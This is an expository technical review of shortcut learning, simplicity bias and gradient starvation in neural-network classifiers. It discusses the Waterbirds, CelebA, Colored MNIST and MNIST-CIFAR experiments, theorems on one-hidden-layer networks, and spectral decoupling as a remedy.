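# Simplicity bias, feature availability and why gradient training prefers shortcuts

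## Features, shortcuts and how reliance on them is measured

A neural network learns to classify by adjusting its weights until it labels a set of training examples correctly. Usually more than one property of the examples predicts the label. Animals in photographs differ in shape, colour and setting, and a network could sort them by any of these. Trained networks tend to rely on the property that is easiest to extract, even when another is more reliable, and they fail on new data in which the easy property no longer predicts the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions of the input.

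Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds that shows the problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

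In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that a network could use to predict the label. In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature because it determines the label both in training and at test time. The background is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in training but not when conditions change. Many papers say "spurious feature" instead, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat the two terms as largely synonymous in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They also distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. The background in Waterbirds has a predictivity of 95%.

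Each combination of label and shortcut defines a group in the data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call groups where the shortcut agrees with the label majority groups, and those where it contradicts the label minority groups. Their second test case was CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. The training counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

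| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

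The division into majority and minority groups fits CelebA less well than Waterbirds. A rule that equates women with blond hair fails on CelebA's largest group, non-blond women. Gender helps predict hair color only for men, since about 2% of them are blond, compared with 24% of the women. A network can therefore label every man "not blond" and be wrong about only the 1,387 who are blond.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues made a third dataset, Colored MNIST, for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by modifying MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape predicts the final label 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green. Colour agrees with the final label in 80% of the images in one of the two training sets, 90% in the other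 and 10% in the test set. Unlike in Waterbirds, the shortcut predicts the training label better than the core feature does.

### Training by gradient descent

A network that chooses between two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, computes a raw score s, called the logit, for each input x. The probability it assigns to the label +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the cross-entropy loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The loss is large when s has the wrong sign, and it approaches but never reaches zero as s moves further in the direction of the correct label.

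The training program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the average loss would rise as each weight increased. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples. Minimizing the average training loss is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it is the standard way to train a classifier.

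An example's contribution to the gradient is the derivative of the logit with respect to the weights, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit. For binary cross-entropy, the size of the second factor is 1/(1 + e^(ys)), where y is the label (±1) and s is the logit. It is 0.5 when ys is 0, 0.12 when ys is 2, and 0.007 when ys is 5. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore hardly changes the weights, whichever feature produced the confidence.

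The margin of a training example is its distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. The margin is negative if the example is on the wrong side. One can measure the distance in the input, as a change in pixels, or in the network's internal representation, and an example can be far from the boundary in one but close to it in the other.

The norm of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Many weight settings can fit the same training data, and the one with the smallest norm is the minimum-norm solution. Among all weight vectors of a linear classifier that give every example a score ys of at least 1, the one with the smallest norm has the largest margin. Gradient descent on cross-entropy loss converges to the direction of this vector when a linear boundary can separate the classes.

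An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to reach zero training error. It can classify most Waterbirds training images by their background and fit the 56 images of waterbirds on land individually, which Sagawa and colleagues informally call memorizing. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show which feature the model uses.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is an approximation for very wide networks. As the width goes to infinity, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model on features fixed at initialization. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) says that such a network can only perform kernel regression with its initialization kernel, where a kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The approximation lets theorists calculate which functions training will fit and how fast, but it ignores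 any change in the network's internal features.

### What "simple" means

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) complained in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the notion of simplicity "remains vague". Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) still found in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that several notions were in use and were not equivalent. Four of them matter for the experiments on shortcuts.

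Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If positive and negative examples lie on either side of a point, the boundary needs one piece. If they alternate in five bands along a line, it needs four. This measure is useful because an experimenter can set it before training any network on the data.

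Other work measures simplicity by frequency. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, while a high-frequency one rises and falls over short distances. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn the low-frequency components of a target function before the high-frequency ones.

Simplicity can also mean a short description. If a function's outputs for all possible inputs are written as a string of zeros and ones, its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints that string. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, so researchers use a compression measure from the Lempel-Ziv family instead, as in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023).

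Finally, some researchers call whatever a network learns early "simple". *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) collects evidence that networks move from linear to nonlinear functions during training (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches of data). It also proposes a version about the data instead of the function, in which a network first learns the differences between class averages, then the covariances, and only later the finer statistics. If "simple" just means "learned early", the claim that networks learn simple features first is true by definition. Testing that claim requires a separate measure of simplicity, chosen in advance.

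These senses often agree, but not always, so a result about "simplicity" in one sense needs further argument before it applies to another. On Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones, different complexity measures correlate well with one another, according to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. But a pattern of a thousand regular stripes has a very short description, since one line of code prints it, yet it has a high frequency and needs 999 cuts. Shah and colleagues point out that gradient methods are known to fail on periodic functions of this sort when there are many bands. A short description therefore does not make a feature easy to learn. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that spectral bias and the bias towards simple statistics of the data are not straightforward generalizations of each other.

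### Measuring reliance

The most direct test of whether a network relies on a feature is to randomize that feature and measure the change in accuracy. Shah and colleagues replace the feature's value in each test example with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, which breaks its link to the label and leaves the other features unchanged. With two equally common labels, accuracy drops to 50% if the network depends only on that feature and stays the same if the network ignores it. They also compare the logits before and after, because a feature can affect the score without changing the predicted label. The experimenter must be able to change each feature separately, so these studies mostly use artificial data.

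Shape and texture can't be varied separately in ordinary photographs, so one way to measure reliance on each is to create images in which they conflict. Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, mostly classified these hybrids by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. The test contains 1,280 hybrids in 16 categories. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the score as n_s/(n_s + n_t), where n_s and n_t are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. The formula excludes hybrids for which a network names neither object, so a network that recognizes few of them can still get an extreme score.

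Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the hybrids are unfair because the texture fills the background as well as the object, and brings colour and bits of outline with it. They weakened one feature at a time. By this measure, a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, depended more on local shape than on texture. It kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the images into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shape.

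Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reply in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that a drop in accuracy reflects both how much the network needs a feature and how much useful information the transformation destroyed. They estimated the damage from hand-designed image statistics and compared blurring with warping at equal damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the earlier ranking. But besides matching the damage, Jiang, Luo and colleagues replaced the earlier study's tile shuffling with warping, and blurring also reduced one of their two measures of preserved shape to 0.57 of its original value. Neither study's ranking can therefore safely be taken as a general fact about convolutional networks. A conflict test still shows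 which feature a network follows when two disagree, but a network can follow texture in a conflict and still need shape for everyday recognition.

If the data have group labels, we can compare error rates across groups. Worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way and got 97.3% average test accuracy, but 60.0% accuracy in the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. The Waterbirds average weights the groups by their share of the training set, so it can be high even though the test set is balanced. Worst-group error is a coarse measure when groups are small. The CelebA test set has 180 images of blond men, so each image changes that group's error rate by more than half a percentage point.

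A method's worst-group score on one dataset is also a poor guide to its score on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts and found only a mild correlation between scores on Waterbirds and on CelebA. The best method on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They argue that the harm a shortcut does depends on how often it accompanies the label, how hard it is to learn, and how hard the intended target is to learn, and that datasets differ in all three.

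These tests don't show how much reliance would be reasonable. A classifier should give some weight to a shortcut that carries real information about the label, so Hermann and colleagues compare the network with the statistically optimal classifier. They generate data from two features with known distributions and score how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut rather than the core feature. They then subtract the optimal classifier's score from the network's. The difference is the shortcut bias, the reliance that predictivity does not explain.

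By this comparison, a network's failure on Colored MNIST is not evidence of a preference for simple features. When the two training sets are pooled in equal parts, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the digit 75%. When they disagree, colour is right nearly twice as often, so the optimal classifier always follows colour and scores 10% on the test set. The standard network in *Invariant Risk Minimization* scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. The same kind of network trained on grey images reached 73.0% at test, so the standard network could have learned the digits, but the training data gave it good statistical reason to prefer colour. Waterbirds provides no such reason to use the background when the bird is recognizable, because the species determines the label in every image.

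## Digits stacked on photographs: networks that use only the simplest feature

To test whether networks prefer features because they are simple, an experimenter needs data in which complex features predict the label at least as well as simple ones. Shah and colleagues built several such datasets. In most of them, each feature alone predicts the label with 100% accuracy, so a classifier has no statistical reason to use one feature and ignore the rest.

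### Slabs

Each synthetic example is a list of numbers, usually 50, each of which is one feature. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. Along each complex feature, called a "slab", positive and negative examples alternate in five or seven bands. Shah and colleagues also rotated the whole dataset at random, so that no feature lined up with a single input of the network.

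Their first dataset combined one linear feature with 49 five-band slabs. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on it, then randomized either the linear feature or all the slabs. They scored each network by AUC, which measures how well the logits rank positive examples above negative ones (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Randomizing the linear feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5 in every network. Randomizing the slabs left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the logits, so the networks were just as confident when the slabs contradicted the linear feature as when they agreed with it.

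Whether networks ignore a feature depends on how complex the other features are. In a second dataset with one five-band slab and 49 seven-band slabs, the networks used only the five-band slab, though they had ignored five-band slabs in the first dataset.

The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the remaining features with the same number of examples. Adding more slabs made no difference, and a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on one linear feature and ignored 249 slabs. Shah and colleagues also tried changing the activation function and the optimizer, penalizing large weights, switching off random units during training (dropout), and scaling the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10, but none of these helped.

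Starting from a network that already used a complex feature, as a NeurIPS reviewer suggested, did have an effect. Shah and colleagues trained a network on seven-band slabs alone, blended its weights with random ones, and continued training on data in which a linear feature had replaced one of the slabs the network didn't use. If random weights made up more than half of the blend, the network ended up using only the linear feature. With a larger share of slab-trained weights, it still relied somewhat on slabs, but much less than before. Even the unblended network, which could already solve the task, began to use the linear feature as well.

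### Digits and photographs

MNIST-CIFAR is the same experiment with images. Each image stacks an MNIST digit on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Images in the negative class show a zero and a car, and those in the positive class show a one and a truck. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Shah and colleagues said they called the digit simpler because linear classifiers trained on each half got 99.9% accuracy on the digits and 68.9% on the photographs. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, still reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

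Shah and colleagues trained GoogLeNet and three other standard convolutional networks on the stacked images. All four reached an AUC of 1.00 and stayed there when the researchers shuffled the photographs among the test images. Shuffling the digits instead reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result. The researchers also searched for one small pattern that would mislead a network when added to any image, and 99.3% of the pattern they found fell on the digit.

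These tests measure what the network's output depends on. A network can represent the photograph internally without using it to produce the output, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence that networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR do represent it to some extent.

### When the simple feature is less reliable

So far the preference for simple features has not reduced accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. To see whether it could, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy by drawing its value at random from between −0.1 and 0.1 in 10% of examples, whatever the label. Half of these values fall on the wrong side of zero, so the feature's predictivity is 95%. The other 49 features were seven-band slabs with a predictivity of 100%.

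They trained fully connected networks of six sizes, trying 180 combinations of training settings for each and keeping the best. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, about what the noisy feature alone allows. The same networks reached about 100% on the slabs alone, so adding a less reliable feature lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

The networks' training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. About 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples have a linear value on the wrong side. A single slab would have accounted for all of them, but the networks evidently fitted most of them by memorizing, since their accuracy was 50% when the linear feature was randomized at test time.

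### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues first tried ensembles on data made up entirely of five-band slabs, with too few training examples for one network to do well. Single networks classified about 75% of test examples correctly. Different networks had learned different slabs, so ensembles of five raised accuracy by roughly 15 points and ensembles of ten by roughly 20. They then combined seven-band slabs with a noisy linear feature with 75% predictivity. Every network used the linear feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of up to ten networks stayed at 75%.

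Adversarial training replaces the training inputs with versions altered, up to a set size, to mislead the current network. Shah and colleagues tested whether this forces a network to use more features, since an attacker would then have to change all of them. Their data had ten five-band slabs with narrow gaps between the bands and ten seven-band slabs with wide gaps. A classifier that uses only the five-band slabs can withstand alterations up to a size of 0.30, while one that uses all twenty features can withstand 0.62. Networks with 1,000 units per layer became fully robust up to 0.25, still using only the five-band slabs. From 0.30 upwards, where they would have needed the seven-band slabs too, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

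On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to over 98%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs, but the supporting table appears to be mislabelled. It lists accuracies near 50% with randomized photographs, even for ordinary networks. This contradicts their other results but would make sense if they had randomized the digits instead.

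### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer prefers a linear feature to a slab. Their theorem concerns examples with d coordinates. The first coordinate equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The second is a three-band slab: it is 0 in negative examples and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, in positive ones. The other d − 2 coordinates are random noise. The network computes

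f(x) = Σ_j v_j · max(0, w_j·x)

where j runs over k hidden units. Each output weight v_j is +1/√k or −1/√k at random and stays fixed. Training changes only the hidden weights w_j, which start as small random numbers with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d). It uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's score ys reaches 1. The theorem requires a number of training examples at least of order d², and a d larger than order √k log k.

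After a constant number of gradient steps, the test error is very likely to be at most one over a polynomial in d. In every hidden unit, the weight on the linear coordinate has magnitude close to 2/√k, while the weight on the slab is at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d), close to its initial value. The linear weight is therefore larger by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms.

The factor √d comes from a cancellation in the first gradient step. All scores are near zero at the start, so every example has the same influence. Each example that activates a hidden unit changes the unit's weight on coordinate i in proportion to y·x_i. For the linear coordinate, this product is 1 in every example, so the changes add up. For the slab coordinate, it is 0 in negative examples and equally often +1 and −1 in positive ones, so the changes almost cancel. They don't cancel completely because the unit is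 active slightly more often on one side of the slab than on the other. This imbalance is of order 1/√d because the slab coordinate is only one of d coordinates with similar starting weights.

The theorem's conditions are far from practice. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of Shah and colleagues noticed that a step in the proof requires d to exceed exp((8c/η)²), where η is the learning rate and c a constant. Even with an unrealistically large learning rate of 1, and c = 10, d would have to exceed e^6400. The meta-reviewer also asked whether the effect needs many complex features, since the theorem has no content when d is 2. Experiments in the published paper show that it doesn't, since networks with 100 hidden units ignored a seven-band slab even when the only other input was one linear feature.

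### Definitions that need no hand-built features

The randomization test only works if the experimenter knows what the features are. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition that avoids this requirement. By their definition, a network shows simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, although the remaining directions would also suffice for accurate classification. To test this, they take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combine the component of x₁ along those few directions (Px₁) with the rest of x₂. If the network responds to the mixture as it does to x₁, only those directions matter to its output.

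The theorem by Morwani and colleagues covers many more kinds of data than the one by Shah and colleagues. It requires the coordinates to be independent given the label, and exactly one of them to separate the classes with a single threshold. At least one other must separate them perfectly with a nonlinear boundary. If training converges, a one-hidden-layer network depends only on the linearly separating coordinate, however many others there are. The proof assumes infinite width and a starting scale at which the hidden weights can change substantially. For the neural tangent kernel approximation, in which these weights hardly change, Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for one specific dataset.

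The researchers used a fixed ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, then trained a small network with 100 hidden units on those numbers. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the two-class version contains only tench (a fish) and English springers (a dog breed).

| Dataset | Directions in P | Test accuracy | Everything outside P swapped | P swapped | New network trained without P |
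|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% |

The 62.5% for Waterbirds is about chance level. Because 77% of the images show landbirds, two images drawn at random share a label 64% of the time. So in all four datasets, a few of the 2,048 directions largely determine the predicted label, and a new network can do nearly as well without them.

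The Waterbirds result is weaker than what Shah and colleagues found. Swapping everything outside P changed the logits by 25% to 39% of their size, whereas shuffling the MNIST-CIFAR photographs left the logits essentially unchanged. Also, any linear classifier for two classes depends on exactly one direction, which can combine the bird's shape, its colour and the background, so a direction is not a feature in the everyday sense. We therefore can't tell from the Waterbirds result whether the network used the bird or the background, or whether what it used was simpler than what it left out.

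Morwani and colleagues also found that separately trained networks make mostly the same mistakes on natural images. When they trained two small networks independently on Waterbirds, 97% of the more accurate network's mistakes were also made by the other. The overlap fell to 85% when they trained the second network without the directions that the first one used. Averaging the logits of this second pair also gave better accuracy on noisy inputs than averaging those of two independently trained networks.

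Both theorems need a feature that separates the classes with one cut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, removed that condition for networks that start with very small weights. While the weights are small, the output is close to zero and the hidden units do not affect one another. Each unit's growth then depends only on the direction v of its weights, through the function

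G(v) = (1/2n) Σ_i y_i · max(0, v·x_i)

The function G (slightly smoothed in the proof) measures how closely a hidden unit's activity follows the label over the n training examples. Units that settle in the directions where G is largest in absolute value grow fastest, and the others become negligible. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the number of hidden units.

They then followed training to its end on data in which no single line separates the classes. Positive examples cluster around two opposite points on one axis, and negative examples around two opposite points on another. In their simulation, almost all of the 4,096 hidden units ended up each pointing at one of the four clusters. Their proof that the rest of the network fades away relies on an assumption about how a four-unit network behaves, and they supported that assumption with further simulations. No complex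 feature competes with the clusters in this dataset, so the theorem explains why a wide network ends up with few distinct features but not why it would rely on a digit rather than a photograph.

### From constructed data to natural images

The NeurIPS reviewers mainly objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a given bias does harm. So they saw a failure on slabs as no evidence that simplicity bias hurts networks trained on ordinary photographs, where it isn't clear whether a "feature" is a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter. Shah and colleagues agreed to limit their claims to the datasets they had built, but defended the design by citing earlier studies of real data that had also found networks using superficial regularities instead of the intended features.

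The bias seems to help on standard benchmarks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments that adapted a network's activation function to each dataset, and concludes that the bias of ordinary ReLU networks (whose units compute max(0, z)) suits MNIST, CIFAR and two similar image datasets extremely well. It also lists shortcut learning as one case where the bias does harm. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut and with equal numbers of examples from each group, if one group is more complex for the network than another.

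A rough check suggests that the bias is less extreme in more natural images. In Waterbirds, a network that used only the background would get almost every waterbird on land wrong. The standard networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained got 60% right in the worst Waterbirds group and 41% in the worst CelebA group, so they did not rely on the shortcut alone. In MNIST-CIFAR, by contrast, the photograph had no measurable influence on the prediction.

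One likely reason is that these datasets contain exceptions to the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov extended MNIST-CIFAR to ten classes and trained a ResNet-18 on images in which the digit always matched the photograph. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recover the photograph's class from the network's last layer. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, against about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone, and fell by 8 points between the 64th and 256th passes through the training data. When 5% of the training images were exceptions, with digits that did not match the photograph, accuracy no longer fell late in training, although the network still favoured the digits.

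But exceptions are not always enough, since the noisy linear feature was wrong just as often and the networks still ignored the slabs. This may be because a wrong linear value was always close to zero, so the simple feature was uninformative in those examples, whereas a mismatched digit, like a forest behind a waterbird, points clearly to the wrong label. The difference in difficulty between the slabs and a single cut may also have been much larger than the difference between a bird and its background. Shah and colleagues did not vary these two factors separately, so their results don't show how large the gap in simplicity has to be before a network ignores the better feature.

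## Gradient starvation: how a feature learned first stops others from being learned

The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on MNIST-CIFAR ignored the photographs, although they could classify photographs well when there were no digits. One explanation is that, under cross-entropy loss, an example contributes less to the gradient as its score m = ys grows. The contribution is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), so once a network has reached m = 5 on an example using one feature, the gradient for learning a second feature from that example is about 75 times smaller than it was at m = 0. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation.

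A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two features always agree with the label, but the first is five times as large, so the model's score is m = 5a + b. If both weights start at zero, each small training step changes a five times as much as b. Because a is also multiplied by five in the score, the first feature always supplies 25/26 of the total. When m reaches 5, the second feature contributes only 0.19. Without the first feature, the second would contribute 1.65 after the same amount of training. It can still reach 1.65 with both features present, because the loss never becomes exactly zero, but training has to last about 3 × 10^16 times as long.

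### A rare feature behind a common one

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for a case in which one feature is more common than another. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two features that occur only in class 1. Every example of class 1 contains the first feature, but only a fraction p of them contain the second. Let a and b be the hidden layer's sensitivity to the two features, and v > 0 the weight that connects it to the output. If both features have the same size, a and b grow at the rates

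a′ = p · v/(1 + e^(v(a+b))) + (1 − p) · v/(1 + e^(va))

b′ = p · v/(1 + e^(v(a+b)))

The second feature gets a signal only from examples that also contain the first, and that signal shrinks as a grows, because a is in the exponent. If b starts at no more than p times a, it stays at or below p times a throughout training.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues stop training when the network gives every example of class 1 a required probability of belonging to that class. They calculate the highest probability it could give to an input that contains only the second feature. If the required probability is 99.99%, the limit is 99% for a feature found in half of the class, 72% for one found in a tenth, and 52% for one found in a hundredth. If the second feature had been alone in its examples, training would have continued until inputs with only that feature also reached 99.99%.

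This result limits the network's confidence, but the network still assigns the input to the right class because b is positive. It makes a mistake only if something else in the input favors the other class. The proof also requires that inputs from the same class resemble one another, that inputs from different classes do not, and that each hidden unit responds to only one class from the start. The authors describe the first of these conditions as very strong.

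Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network on photographs of dogs and cats, after brightening the dog pictures and darkening the cat pictures. The network correctly classified 100% of test images altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that brightness, as the most frequent feature, had starved all the others. But brightness is also far simpler than the shape of an animal, since a network can measure it by adding up the pixel values, so we can't tell from this experiment whether frequency or simplicity was responsible.

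*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a different effect in reinforcement learning, in which updates vanish when all sampled answers to a question get the same reward.

### Features as directions in the space of weights

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition that doesn't depend on hand-picked features. They used the neural tangent kernel approximation, in which the logits of the n training examples are a linear function of the weights, Φθ, where θ is the change in the weights since initialization. Each row of the matrix Φ lists how much one example's logit changes with each weight. Multiplying each row by its example's label, +1 or −1, gives the matrix YΦ. The product YΦθ lists all the scores m, leaving aside the logits at initialization.

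The next step is a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the size of each:

YΦ = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the space of weights, and Pezeshki and colleagues define a feature as one such direction. The size s_j is the strength of feature j. The entry u_ij of U measures how much of feature j is present in example i, and it is negative if the feature counts against the correct label there. The network's response to feature j, written z_j, is s_j times the distance that the weights have moved in that direction. An example's score is then the sum of the responses, weighted by how much of each feature it contains:

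m_i = Σ_j u_ij · z_j

A feature's strength depends on how much it affects the logits and how many examples contain it. The first belongs to availability and the second is one part of predictivity, so a result about strength can't separate their effects. Hermann and colleagues later varied availability and predictivity separately. The labels don't affect strength, because multiplying rows by +1 or −1 doesn't change the singular values. U reflects how well a feature agrees with the labels.

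### The two-feature theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the cross-entropy loss:

L = Σ_i log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Minimizing this directly is difficult because every weight affects every example. They get around the problem by rewriting the loss of each example as a maximum over a new variable α between 0 and 1:

log(1 + e^(−m)) = max over α of [H(α) − αm], where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α)

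The maximum occurs at α = 1/(1 + e^m), so α_i is exactly the training signal left in example i. For fixed values of α, the best weights are θ = (1/λ)ΦᵀYα, a sum of the examples' derivatives, each weighted by its remaining signal. Substituting these weights back leaves a problem in α alone. Gradient ascent on it, with a learning rate η, gives

dα/dt = η · [log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) · U S² Uᵀ α]

The last term is the list of scores m written in terms of α. Its matrix U S² Uᵀ has an entry for each pair of examples, and that entry is large if the two share strong features. Fitting one example therefore raises the scores of similar examples and reduces the signal left in them.

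Pezeshki and colleagues point out that this equation ends at the same solution as training but doesn't describe the path the weights take to get there. They therefore define starvation in terms of the final responses, marked with a star. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, meaning that the final response to feature 2 would be smaller if feature 1 were stronger.

There are two cases in which no feature affects another and the equation (after an approximation for small α) has an exact solution. Either all features have the same strength, or each feature occurs in only one example. The theorem starts from the second case and adds a small overlap δ between two features:

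| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 − δ²) | −δ |
| Example 2 | δ | √(1 − δ²) |

If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, it starves feature 2. The network learns feature 2 mainly from example 2, where a little of feature 1 also counts towards the correct label. A stronger feature 1 raises the score of this example, which leaves less signal for learning feature 2. In a numerical illustration with a larger overlap of 0.6, Pezeshki and colleagues raised the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6 while keeping that of feature 2 at 2. The response to feature 1 rose and the response to feature 2 fell.

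The theorem assumes the neural tangent kernel approximation, two classes, a small overlap and weight decay that is weak compared with the strengths. It also compares only the end points of training. Unlike the two-weight model, it therefore doesn't directly support the usual description of starvation, in which one feature is learned early and another is held back.

### Examples that contradict the stronger feature

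The theorem also requires δ to be positive, so that feature 1 supports the correct label in both examples. In Pezeshki and colleagues' formula, the effect of s₁² on z₂* is proportional to −δ. If δ is negative, feature 1 points to the wrong label in example 2, as the background does for a waterbird on land. The effect then changes sign, so a stronger shortcut increases the final response to the other feature.

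The arithmetic of the loss leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples, and a network relies on it so heavily that m is 5 in those examples and −5 in the exceptions. The exceptions then supply 89% of the total training signal, although they make up only 5% of the data. So starvation can explain why a network ignores photographs when the digits always predict the label. It less easily explains why a network keeps relying on the background in Waterbirds, because the 240 exceptions in the training set should push it strongly towards using the bird.

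An overparameterized network can respond to that push by memorizing the exceptions. Their scores are then high as well, which leaves little signal for learning the bird from any image. The background and the memorized details have together starved the core feature. But starvation doesn't explain why the network memorized the exceptions instead of learning the feature that predicts the label in all of them.

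Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection to simplicity bias in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their view, it describes early training but doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. They also constructed a simple linear dataset to which the starvation theorem does not apply. The dataset has a core feature that is always right and a shortcut that is ten times as large but right only 90% of the time. The theorem requires different examples to be almost perpendicular, but in this dataset any two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value overlap heavily. Ordinary training still produced a classifier that relied on the shortcut, and its accuracy was below 40% when the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. They attribute this to margin maximization.

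### Penalizing logits instead of weights

Pezeshki and colleagues used their equations to design a remedy, which they call spectral decoupling. It replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the logits:

L = Σ_i log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2) · Σ_i m_i²

To see what this changes, we can write both penalties in terms of the responses. Weight decay charges Σ_j z_j²/s_j², so the same response costs more for a weak feature than for a strong one. The new penalty charges Σ_j z_j², and the strengths drop out. The equation for the remaining signal becomes

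dα_i/dt = η · [log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − α_i/λ]

No other example appears in it any more, whatever the overlap between features, so fitting one example no longer reduces the signal in another.

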